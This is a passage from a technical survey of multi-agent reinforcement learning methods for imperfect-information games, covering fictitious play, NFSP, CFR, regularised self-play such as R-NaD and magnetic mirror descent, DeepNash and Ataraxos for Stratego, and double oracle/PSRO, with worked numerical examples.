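| Drawing A or B once per game | 0.5 | 0.9 |

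In the last row, the player tosses a coin before the game and follows the chosen policy to the end. Out of 200 games, the player follows A in 100 and continues in 90 of them, always going left. The player follows B in the other 100 and continues in 10, always going right. The second decision therefore comes up 100 times, and the player goes left in 90 of them. The plain average is wrong because it weights A and B equally at a decision that B rarely reaches.

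The error also changes payoffs. Suppose that, against some fixed opponent, stopping earns 0, going left earns 1 and going right loses 1. A then earns 0.9 on average and B loses 0.1, so a player who draws one of them with equal probability for each game earns 0.4 on average, while the plain average earns 0. The proof that average policies approach equilibrium requires the average policy's payoff to equal the average payoff of its members, which is not true here.

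The correct probability of action a at an information state is

p̄(a) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ pᵢ(a) / Σ wᵢ xᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of past policy i, pᵢ(a) is the probability that it gives to action a, and xᵢ is its reach, the product of the probabilities of the player's own earlier actions on the way to that state. In the example, going left gets (0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The deal and the opponent's actions also affect how often the state comes up, but they affect it equally for every policy of this player, so they cancel. If a new best response never reaches a state, its reach there is zero and the average at that state doesn't change.

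Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, used this formula to run fictitious play directly on information states, a method they called XFP. Each iteration goes through the whole game to find the best responses and then updates the averages. They compared XFP on Leduc poker with an earlier method that gave every new response a weight of 1/(t+1) at every state, regardless of how likely that response was to reach the state. Over five runs of 400,000 iterations each, the earlier method stayed noisy, while XFP reliably got much closer to equilibrium.

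### Replacing the full pass with samples

Large games have too many states to visit them all in each iteration. The same paper therefore introduced fictitious self-play, which replaces both steps with learning from sampled games. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response, and supervised learning estimates the average policy by learning to predict recorded actions.

The theory allows approximate best responses as long as their errors shrink to zero over time. Fictitious play makes this easier because the opponent's average changes less and less. In iteration 100, the average moves by about one per cent, so an exact best response to the old average is within one per cent of the payoff range of the best possible result against the new one. The learner can start from its previous solution and make only a small correction. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount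 of learning per iteration guarantees convergence.

In tests with 300 seconds of training, XFP beat the sampled version on ordinary six-card Leduc poker but learned more slowly on 60-card Leduc. On a poker endgame with about 10 million states but only about 4,000 information states, the sampled version reached a NashConv of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. Some hands in that endgame were more likely than others, so sampling concentrated on the common situations, while XFP spent the same computation on all of them.

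### Neural Fictitious Self-Play

The 2015 method stored its average policy in a table of counts. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks and called the result Neural Fictitious Self-Play, or NFSP. Each player has two networks and two memories. The best-response network estimates how much each action will earn, and its policy picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random exploration. The average-policy network outputs probabilities that imitate the player's own past best responses. Training then goes as follows:

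1. Before each game, each player picks the best-response policy with probability η, which Heinrich and Silver set to 0.1, and otherwise the average policy. The player keeps that choice until the game ends.
2. The player stores every step of the game in the first memory: the information state, the action, the reward and the next information state.
3. If the player was using the best-response policy, it also stores each information state and action in the second memory.
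4. At regular intervals, the trainer updates the best-response network on samples from the first memory, using deep Q-learning, and trains the average-policy network to predict the actions in the second.

Q-learning can learn about one policy from games that another policy played, so the best-response network can use all the data. The second memory takes only games that the best-response policy played from start to finish. The more often a best response reaches a state, the more examples of that state it adds, so the memory accounts for reach without a formula. If A and B from the table were two past responses, the memory would hold nine examples of going left for every one of going right, and the network would learn to go left with probability 0.9.

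The first memory keeps only recent play, because the best response has to suit the opponent's current average. The second has to represent the whole of training, so it uses reservoir sampling. Once a 2-million-entry memory is full, it stores entry number n with probability 2 million/n, overwriting a random older entry. After 20 million entries, every entry, from the first to the last, has a one in ten chance of being in the memory.

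The parameter η balances the training requirements of the two networks. If both players always used their average policies, the best-response network would train against the right opponent, but the average-policy network would have no best responses to imitate. With η at 0.1, each player faces the opponent's average policy in 90 per cent of games and its newest response in the rest. Heinrich and Silver justify this mixture as a short-term forecast of the opponent's average policy, which is about to move towards the newest response.

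NFSP compresses a whole pool of past responses into one network. An explicit version of fictitious play would save every best response and draw one for each game. The average-policy network approximates the same mixture with a fixed number of weights, however long training runs, and produces its probabilities in a single evaluation. But a trainer can't extract an individual past response from the network to play against it, or decide later to give some responses more weight. The network's accuracy is also limited by the size of its sample of past play and by how well it imitates that sample.

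### Results on Leduc and limit hold'em

On Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, which XFP typically needs about 1,000 full passes through the game to match. Larger networks did better. Heinrich and Silver also changed one component at a time. Training diverged when the second memory kept only a window of recent play, and progress stalled when they raised η to 0.5.

They also tested plain deep Q-learning, in which both players always act on their latest value estimates. Its deterministic policy was highly exploitable, as expected. More surprisingly, its average behaviour over training didn't approach equilibrium either, even though they measured that average with the same kind of network and memory that NFSP uses. In NFSP, the average also serves as the opponent. Heinrich and Silver attribute the different results to the training data, because the latest policies produce similar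 games that cover few situations, while the slowly changing average gives the networks a steadier stream of data.

NFSP also learned two-player limit Texas hold'em, a far larger game, from the cards and the betting record, with no hand-built features. Heinrich and Silver tested it against the three best programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition and measured results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 by this measure, and human experts typically win 40 to 60 in online high-stakes games.

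| Opponent | NFSP's result per hand |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost to all three, but by margins similar to those among the stronger half of the competition's entrants. This was impressive in 2016 for a program that learned from scratch, but it is weaker evidence that NFSP was close to equilibrium. In these matches, NFSP always took its average network's most probable action, which did better against SmooCT during training than sampling from the network's probabilities. Such a policy can do well against particular programs and still be easy to exploit for an opponent designed to beat it, and the paper does not measure exploitability in hold'em.

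Researchers still use NFSP when simpler self-play methods keep cycling between strategies, although in recent benchmarks it has not beaten well-tuned policy-gradient methods. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) studies a patrolling drone that hides its battery level from an attacker. Two independent Q-learners cycled because each kept responding to the other's current policy, so the paper uses NFSP instead and reports the average policy.

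### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The main alternative that also uses averaging is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which CFR+ in the previous section builds on. It runs a regret-matching learner, as described there, at every information state instead of computing best responses. Each learner's regrets are weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to its state, leaving out the player's own choices. With this weighting, keeping regret low at every state keeps it low for the whole game. The average policies, weighted by the player's own probability of reaching each state, therefore approach equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues describe CFR as the usual gold standard for games small enough to store in tables, and it generally converges faster than fictitious play. *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation* shows that CFR amounts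 to a smoothed form of fictitious play. The largest games do not fit in tables, so Deep CFR trains one network to estimate the accumulated regrets and a second to estimate the average policy, as described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) changes how the first network learns, but its method still fills a reservoir with past policies and trains a separate network to average them.

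## Stabilising a single model with regularisation

Regularised self-play trains a single current model and adds a penalty to each player's objective for straying from a reference policy. The penalty damps the cycling in self-play until the newest policy converges, so the method doesn't need to average past policies.

### How a penalty damps the cycle

In the game f(x, y) = xy, players who followed their slopes circled the equilibrium forever. If each player also has a penalty of α/2 times the square of its own distance from zero, x changes at rate −y − αx and y changes at rate x − αy. Then x² + y² changes at rate −2α(x² + y²), so the players spiral in to the equilibrium.

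With steps of finite size h, each step pushes the players outwards, and the penalty must be strong enough to offset this. If both players move at once, a step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − αh)² + h². With h = 0.1 and no penalty, the factor is 1.01 and the players drift outwards. With α = 0.1 it is 0.990 and they converge. With α = 0.01 it is 1.008, so the penalty is too weak for that step size. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2α/(1 + α²), so a penalty ten times weaker needs steps about ten times smaller.

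For policies, the usual penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference ρ,

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a))

which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on actions that ρ rarely plays. If ρ is uniform, the penalty equals a constant minus α times the entropy of π, so it is the same thing as an entropy bonus of strength α.

The penalty also changes the fixed point. If q(a) is the average payoff of action a against the current opponent, a penalised player does best with π(a) proportional to ρ(a) · exp(q(a)/α). With a uniform reference, this policy gives better actions more weight but still plays every action with some probability. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) derives this fixed point for the uniform case. When both players satisfy it, economists call the pair a quantal response equilibrium.

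### The fixed point on weighted rock-paper-scissors

With a uniform reference and a regularisation strength of 1, the fixed point of weighted rock-paper-scissors is rock 0.372, paper 0.389 and scissors 0.239. Against that mixture, rock earns 2 × 0.239 − 0.389 = 0.089, paper earns 0.133 and scissors earns −0.355. The exponentials of those payoffs are 1.093, 1.142 and 0.701, and dividing each by their sum gives back the same three probabilities. A best responder would always play paper, so the mixture's exploitability is 0.133. That is lower than the 0.333 of uniform play, but training for longer would not reduce it further.

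Reducing the strength moves the fixed point towards the equilibrium of 1/4, 1/2, 1/4:

| Strength α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.123 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0035 |

Halving the regularisation strength α from 1 barely reduces exploitability, but once α is small, exploitability is about 0.35α. One remedy is therefore to lower α gradually (annealing), with smaller and smaller steps to keep the spiral turning inwards.

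The other remedy keeps the regularisation strength at 1 and changes the reference policy. The players train until they reach the fixed point, adopt it as the new reference, and train again. The last column of the next table shows the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy, which starts at 0.059 for uniform play.

| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability | Distance to equilibrium |
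|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.133 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.157 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.118 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.060 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.121 | 0.008 |

Exploitability fluctuates because the policies still rotate around the equilibrium, but their distance from it falls by about a third every round. After fifteen rounds, exploitability is at most about 0.02. A trainer who plotted only the first five rounds might well conclude that the method was failing.

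The regularisation strength still matters when the reference moves. At 0.1, each new reference would cut the distance about fiftyfold, but the players would take much longer to settle in each round.

### Regularised Nash Dynamics

Regularised Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD, is the moving-reference scheme in its full form. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe three repeated steps:

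1. Transform the reward. When a player takes action a, subtract η ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) from that player's payoff and add the same amount to the opponent's. Here η is the strength of the penalty.
2. Let both players learn in the transformed game until their policies stop changing.
3. Make the resulting policies the new references and return to step 1.

The opponent's share in step 1 keeps the game zero-sum. A player's action at that moment can't affect this share, so the share doesn't change which action is best.

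Step 2 uses replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better than average it does. The proof that this converges uses a quantity that can only fall, called a Lyapunov function. Let D be the sum, over both players, of the KL divergence from the resting point to the current policy. Without the penalty, and with an equilibrium (π₁*, π₂*) that mixes over every action, D changes at the rate

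J(π₁, π₂*) − J(π₁*, π₂)

Every action earns the same against an equilibrium policy that gives all actions positive probability, so both terms equal the value of the game and the rate of change of D is zero. The players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium, as they did on the circle. With the penalty, the payoff terms still cancel, but the rate becomes −η(D + D′), where D′ is the divergence measured in the other direction. After time τ, D is therefore at most e^(−ητ) times its initial value.

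In the paper's example, matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, both reference policies start at 99.9 per cent heads and η is 0.2. After the first round, one player chooses heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other 26.3 per cent. This round lowers the exploitability only from 0.998 to about 0.63, and further rounds bring it towards zero.

The theory comes from *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020). Unpenalised learners were known to keep returning near their starting point in matrix games, and the paper extended this result to sequential games with hidden information, under a monotonicity condition. It also proved that several reward transformations make the learners converge to a slightly altered equilibrium, and showed how to recover the original equilibrium when it gives every action a positive probability.

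### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD changes the reward. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, introduced, puts the penalty into the policy update:

π_new = argmax over π of [ Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old) ]

The first term rewards actions that do well against the current opponent. The second pulls the policy towards ρ, which the paper calls the magnet. The third makes it costly to move far from the previous policy, so η is now a step size. The solution has a closed form:

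π_new(a) is proportional to [ π_old(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(η q(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

When α = 0, the magnet has no effect and the formula becomes the multiplicative-weights rule, which is chaotic in self-play. When η is very large, the old policy has almost no effect and the player moves almost directly to the penalised best response.

Suppose both players of weighted rock-paper-scissors play rock with probability 0.8, paper with 0.1 and scissors with 0.1, the magnet is uniform, α = 1 and η = 1/4. The expected payoffs are 0.1 for rock, 0.7 for paper and −1.5 for scissors. One update changes the probabilities to 0.74 for rock, 0.16 for paper and 0.10 for scissors, whereas a full best response would play only paper.

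Sokota and colleagues proved that if the step size η is at most α/L², where α is the penalty strength and L is the largest payoff in the matrix, each simultaneous update divides the upper bound on the distance to the penalised equilibrium by 1 + ηα. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, L is 2. With α = 1 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves about every three updates. With α = 0.1, halving it takes about 277 updates. These are worst-case figures, but they show why a trainer would start with a strong penalty.

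This guarantee assumes a fixed magnet and a fixed strength, so it covers convergence only to the penalised equilibrium. In *NashDreamer*, which trains policies inside a learned model of the game, Holeček and Lisý (2026) contrast this with R-NaD, which provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. In sequential games, the proof for magnetic mirror descent also needs a representation that tracks the probabilities of whole sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning uses a version that applies the update separately at each information state. This version converged in the experiments, but its convergence has not been proved.

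To get from the penalised equilibrium to the real one, Sokota and colleagues tried both remedies on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and two other small games. One version lowered the strength and the step size together, and the other let the magnet trail behind the current policy. The latest policies converged in both versions, and both roughly matched or beat CFR, though CFR+ did best. On Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier penalised method had needed 200,000.

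### PPO with an annealed entropy bonus, and what clipping does

PPO already contains most of these parts, since its entropy bonus acts as a uniform magnet and its clipping limits each update. A trainer can therefore run ordinary PPO in self-play with a large entropy bonus that shrinks over the run. Rudolph and colleagues point out that the bonuses that work in these games are larger than those usual in single-agent problems, which may be one reason earlier papers reported poor results for PPO.

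PPO with clipping and magnetic mirror descent have the same resting point if they use the same entropy bonus at each decision, but they are not equivalent in general. When a policy stops changing, its probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so both methods rest at π(a) proportional to exp(q(a)/α).

Magnetic mirror descent and PPO can take different steps from the same policy. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, rock earns 1/3, paper 0 and scissors −1/3 against uniform play. Starting from uniform play without the entropy bonus, magnetic mirror descent with η = 1/4 moves to rock 0.36, paper 0.33 and scissors 0.31. If every payoff were ten times smaller, it would move about a tenth as far. PPO would reach rock 0.40, paper 0.33 and scissors 0.27 in both cases if its clipped objective were optimised all the way to the clipping limit. The KL term scales the step to the size of the advantage,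 while clipping only removes the incentive to go beyond a fixed limit. Near an equilibrium the advantages are small and noisy, so this difference matters most when precision is important. In real runs, PPO's learning rate and small number of passes often stop it before the limit.

Rudolph and colleagues think that how updates are limited clearly matters in tabular games, where good results need high precision, but find it less clear that it matters with neural networks. In 2022, Sokota and colleagues built magnetic mirror descent by changing the KL term in a standard PPO program, then compared the two methods on phantom tic-tac-toe and abrupt dark hex. Magnetic mirror descent lowered approximate exploitability, while PPO did not do so reliably. However, they had tuned the strength and step size of their own method and left PPO at its default settings. In a later benchmark of 7,000 runs, tuned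 PPO did much better. Tuned PPO is therefore a reasonable substitute for magnetic mirror descent in a large game, although its update rule is different.

### When a uniform reference gets in the way

A uniform reference pulls the policy towards every legal action, including useless ones. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tests how much harm this does in modified versions of three games: a biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a four-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel. The forfeit versions add a forfeit action to every decision, with a worse result than any normal outcome of the game. The navigation versions replace each decision with a small grid, on which the player has to walk to the square for an action, such as rock, before time runs out. A player who doesn't reach any square forfeits.

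In the navigation version of rock-paper-scissors, a strong entropy bonus kept the policy moving almost at random, so it kept forfeiting. With a bonus that shrank linearly, the policy learned nothing for about 7 million steps. By the time the bonus was weak enough for the policy to reach the squares reliably, it was too weak to make the policy mix its moves, and the policy settled on playing almost only one move. A bonus that shrank as a power of the training time left exploitability high throughout.

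EMAgnet replaces the uniform reference with a moving average of the policy's own network weights. After each PPO update, the average moves a fraction τ of the way towards the current weights, and the loss adds a constant multiple of KL(average policy, current policy). With τ = 0.001, the average covers roughly the last thousand updates. Magnetic mirror descent uses the opposite order inside the KL term. EMAgnet's penalty becomes very large if the current policy drops an action that the average still plays, which makes it harder to forget an old strategy during a cycle. As the policy stops forfeiting, the average gradually stops too, so the penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards forfeiting.

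This is only loosely an average policy in the sense of fictitious play, because averaging a network's weights generally does not average its action probabilities, and recent weights count for more. The trailing magnet in magnetic mirror descent instead averaged the probabilities at every information state, which is impractical with a neural network.

EMAgnet did no better than the entropy bonuses on ordinary biased rock-paper-scissors, but adding the single forfeit action put it ahead. In the navigation version it converged within 2 million steps, and it also beat both entropy schedules in the navigation versions of Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. The comparison used 24 random seeds and a parameter search for each method, but the underlying games are small. The averaged network was usually less exploitable than the newest one, which kept circling close to the equilibrium. Straka, Lisý and Schmid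 (2026) likewise found in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a moving average of the weights was consistently the stronger policy to deploy.

### Changing where games start

Starting some training games in the middle can also help a learner find hard moves. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, took starting positions from recorded games. They tested the idea on similar navigation games, with a time limit that allowed no wasted steps. A player has five options per step, including standing still, and at most 252 shortest paths lead to a square ten steps away, so random play reaches a given square at that distance less than once in 38,000 tries. At twenty steps, it does so less than once in 500 million.

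The recorded games came from a program that chose its strategic moves at random but always navigated correctly. In Goofspiel with ten-step walks, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, and with twenty-step walks it learned nothing useful. Runs that started from recorded positions kept improving at both walk lengths. Starting from these positions helped both with an entropy bonus and with EMAgnet's moving average.

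With hidden information, though, changing the starting positions can change the game. Suppose that in the paper version of rock-paper-scissors, with the double prize for rock, every training game starts after the first player has laid a note face down. If the notes are equally often rock, paper and scissors, the second player should always play rock. In the original game, the first player could exploit this by always writing paper. During training the first player can't, because the altered start fixes the second player's beliefs about the note, which in the original game depend on the first player's policy.

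Lanier and colleagues built a game with this weakness. When every training game began from a recorded position, exploitability settled above 0.7, even without navigation. Starting half the games normally, and adding a flag to the players' observations to mark the kind of start, largely removed the bias. The network learned two related policies with shared navigation skills, and the normal-start policy was used for testing. In Kuhn poker and Goofspiel they saw little bias even without normal starts, so the problem depends on the game. But the flag is an easy precaution against a bias that would not show up in results against the training opponent.

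### Noisy advantages

Regularisation doesn't help if the learner has poor estimates of which actions worked. PPO usually computes advantages by generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the step-to-step changes in the critic's prediction after an action. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls how much later changes count.

Fan and Farina show that in games with hidden information this sum stays noisy even if the critic is perfect. In matching pennies, suppose both players are at equilibrium and the first has picked heads. Heads is as good as tails, so its true advantage is zero. With λ = 1, however, the estimate is +1 or −1, depending on the second player's coin. The estimate is right on average, but the learner needs about 100 games to reduce the typical error to 0.1. Most of this noise fades in single-agent training as the policy becomes more certain, but it remains in self-play because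 the equilibrium policies are random.

Their remedy trains the critic to predict the value of every action and then averages over the probabilities of future actions, whereas the standard method uses only the sampled action. This lowered exact exploitability by more than 15 per cent on mid-sized games compared with tuned versions of PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a related method. The correction replaces the noise from sampled actions with any errors in the critic's predictions.

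### DeepNash

Stratego was the first large test of regularised self-play. Two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each on a 10-by-10 board, with more than 10³³ possible arrangements, and try to capture the opponent's flag. Each player sees where the enemy pieces stand but not what a piece is until a battle reveals it. Search methods from poker track every hand the opponent might hold, which is impossible with this many arrangements.

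DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind, used R-NaD with a neural network and no search. Because games are long, it applied the reward transformation at every move. After a fixed number of learning steps, the current policy became the next reference, and the reward changed smoothly from one reference to the next to avoid sudden disruptions to learning.

A network that turns scores into probabilities gives every legal move some chance, and in games with hundreds of moves an occasional blunder can lose the game. DeepNash therefore removed moves whose probability fell below a threshold late in training and filtered out remaining obvious mistakes during play, so the policy it competed with differed from the last output of R-NaD.

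DeepNash won more than 97 per cent of its games against existing Stratego programs. In April 2022 it played 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, won 42 and came third in the site's rankings. That was the first expert-level result in the game, but it was weaker evidence than it appeared. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who were comparing DeepNash with their own 2025 program, report that Gravon's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 players and that the strongest players had mostly moved elsewhere. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know that they were facing a program with a fixed policy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. DeepNash did less well in an open demonstration at the 2023 world championship, where it won 19 games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it won.

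DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games. One of its lead developers recalls that training took two to three months on 1,024 of Google's processor nodes, which would have cost about $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which needed 163 million training games, about a thirty-fourth as many. Training took a week on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and a network that predicts hidden pieces took another four days on four of them. Training both cost less than $8,000.

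One network arranges the pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the same games. The arranging network has an entropy bonus. The moving network has a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that first picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random. Choosing uniformly among all legal moves would favour Scouts, which often have many moves because they can travel any distance in a straight line.

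Both penalties shrink in proportion to t^(−0.3), where t is the training iteration. Over the run's roughly 42,000 iterations, the moving network's coefficient falls from 0.05 to about 0.002. Its learning rate stays at the maximum for about 2,300 iterations and then falls twentyfold. Updates therefore shrink along with the penalty, as the step-size condition in the small games requires. The penalty never reaches zero, so some of the bias from the reference remains.

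Sokota and colleagues found that the program stayed weak if the penalty shrank too slowly. If it shrank too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play became nearly deterministic, and after that it learned little and was often easy to exploit. In runs with three random seeds, removing the annealing of either the penalty or the learning rate materially changed playing strength.

Ataraxos limits updates with PPO's clipped ratio, a KL penalty towards the policy that played the games, a cap on the size of each gradient and the falling learning rate. Sokota and colleagues report that the four have complementary benefits, which implies that clipping does not do the same job as the KL penalty.

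Some of the savings have little to do with regularisation. A fast simulator ran on the same processors as the networks. The moving network also trained on at most a quarter of its positions, those with the largest estimated advantages. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster and, unexpectedly, improved what the network learned from each game. Its advantage estimates used λ = 0.5, well below the 0.95 of many PPO programs. The low value fits Fan and Farina's account of noise building up over sampled moves, although the paper does not test the link. The playing strength of the two systems could not be compared in a direct match, because DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer runs.

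Ataraxos doesn't simply play the moving network's output. Before each move, it takes these steps:

1. The guessing network draws possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, based on what Ataraxos has seen.
2. The program plays out 1,000 continuations, with at least one for each legal move and each guess. Each is 40 moves long, with the moving network playing both sides.
3. It averages the network's predictions at the final positions, which gives a value for each legal move.
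4. It makes one update of magnetic mirror descent at the current position only, with a coefficient of 0.002 towards the reference and 0.02 towards the network's own policy, and draws its move from the result.

This takes about 1.26 seconds a move. Search raised the model's rating on the Elo scale of playing strength from 2095 to 2218, an expected score of about 67 per cent against the version without search. Without the pull towards the network's own policy, the rating fell to 1733, far below the rating with no search. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to the search fitting quirks of the moving network that other opponents don't share. Dropping the pull towards the reference lowered the rating much less, to 2174.

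In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. He received a bonus for each win or draw. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an online archive of the games, records 15 wins for the program, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This makes the match a better test of exploitability than DeepNash's anonymous games, though one person can miss a weakness in 20 games that an opponent trained to exploit the program would find.

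The match doesn't show how much of the margin came from search, because the program used it throughout. Results from Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side, give a rough idea. Without search, a version of Ataraxos trained for that variant beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, although he had by then played 50 games against a closely related version. The network from regularised self-play was already slightly ahead of the best human player in that variant, and search widened the lead.

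## Building a pool from best responses: double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past policy the same weight, so a weak early policy still affects training long after better ones have joined the pool. The double oracle algorithm, which H. Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, also collects best responses, but it weights them by solving the meta-game between the two players' pools.

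### The double oracle algorithm

1. Start each player's pool with one policy.
2. Fill in a payoff table with the average result of every policy in one pool against every policy in the other.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of that table. It gives each player a mixture over its own pool.
4. Find each player's best response to the opponent's mixture, searching all the policies in the full game.
5. If neither response earns more than the player's own mixture, stop and output the two mixtures. Otherwise add the responses to the pools and return to step 2.

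An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each player. Step 3 is easy in two-player zero-sum games because linear programming solves such a table quickly. Step 4 takes most of the computation.

On weighted rock-paper-scissors, with both pools starting at rock, the run takes three rounds:

| Round | Pool | Meta-game solution (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response | Exploitability |
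|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | 0, 1, 0 | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | None gains | 0 |

In round 2, paper beats rock, so the meta-game solution plays only paper. Training against the latest opponent also went from rock to paper to scissors, but then returned to rock. Here rock and paper are still in the pool when scissors is added, so the meta-game includes all three moves. Even with the better of its two tie-breaking rules, fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.001 after 1,025 rounds.

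The comparison makes double oracle look better than it is, because its final pool contained every move, so solving the last table meant solving the whole game. The algorithm saves work only when a good mixture needs a small fraction of the available policies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, report that this is often the case, since tens or hundreds of rounds tend to be enough for strong play, even in games with too many states to list.

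### Why it stops at an equilibrium

If both best responses in a round are already in the pools, the algorithm stops. This is because the mixtures are an equilibrium of the table, so no policy in either pool earns more than its player's mixture. Every round before the last therefore adds at least one new policy. Some deterministic policy is always a best response, and a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm eventually stops. At that point, no policy in the full game gains against either mixture, so the two mixtures are a Nash equilibrium.

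The payoffs of the two best responses are also exactly those in the exploitability formula, so a double oracle run gives its exploitability every round without extra computation.

Part of the guarantee still holds when responses are approximate. Suppose the learner's response falls short of the true best response by at most ε₁, and the algorithm stops when that response gains no more than ε₂. Then the true best response gains at most ε₁ + ε₂. *XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a variant of double oracle, and the same argument covers the original. For example, if the learner is within 0.05 of the best response and the stopping threshold is 0.01, neither player can gain more than 0.06.

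Reinforcement learning gives no bound on ε₁. A learner stuck on a plateau produces the same flat training curve as one that has finished, so a run can stop while its mixture is still easy to exploit. The counting argument also fails, because neural networks usually produce stochastic policies, of which there are infinitely many. If the trainer fills the table by simulation, the meta-game is also slightly wrong. In a game with payoffs of +1 or −1, an entry estimated from 1,000 games has a typical error of about 0.03.

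### Policy-Space Response Oracles

Policy-Space Response Oracles, or PSRO, is double oracle with reinforcement learning in step 4. Lanctot and colleagues introduced it in 2017. The pool starts with a policy that plays at random. In each round, the trainer creates a new network for each player and draws an opponent from the meta-game mixture before every game. That opponent doesn't learn, so any single-agent reinforcement learning method works. The trainer then plays the new policies against the pool to fill in the missing table entries, and the number of missing entries grows every round.

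Step 3 can use different solvers. An equilibrium of the table often gives most of the pool zero weight, so the next response never plays against those policies and may play badly in positions that only they reach. Lanctot and colleagues therefore tried solvers that guarantee every policy a minimum weight, set by an exploration parameter γ. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each gets at least 4 per cent. On Leduc poker, the best γ they found was 0.4 for lowering NashConv and 0.1 for beating fixed opponents.

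PSRO improved faster than Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) early in training on Leduc poker, then levelled off at a higher exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because NFSP's average-policy network can randomise separately at every decision, while a PSRO player picks one policy at random at the start of the game and follows it to the end. However, PSRO earned more than NFSP against fixed, weaker opponents.

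The same paper tested whether a pool prevents a policy from adapting too closely to one training partner. In a laser-tag game where each player sees only nearby squares, independent learners that had trained together scored well, but pairing policies from separate runs lowered the scores by 34 per cent on one map and 72 per cent on another. With a ten-level pool, the losses were 5.5 and 15 per cent. A hit gives one player a point without taking one from the other, so the game is not zero-sum, and the drop in score is evidence of overfitting but little evidence about exploitability.

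### Exploitability can rise from one round to the next

Double oracle reaches an equilibrium if it runs to completion, but in large games people usually stop it early. The mixture after 20 rounds can be easier to exploit than the one after 10.

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game of three moves, A, B and C. B beats A by one point, C beats B by two, and A and C tie. If both pools start with only A, the best response is B and the exploitability is 1. Both pools then contain A and B, so the meta-game solution is always to play B, which loses two points to C. Exploitability doubles to 2 because the meta-game solution protects a player only against policies already in the opponent's pool. (The paper reports the sum over both players, which is twice as large.) Raising C's margin over B makes the increase as large as we like.

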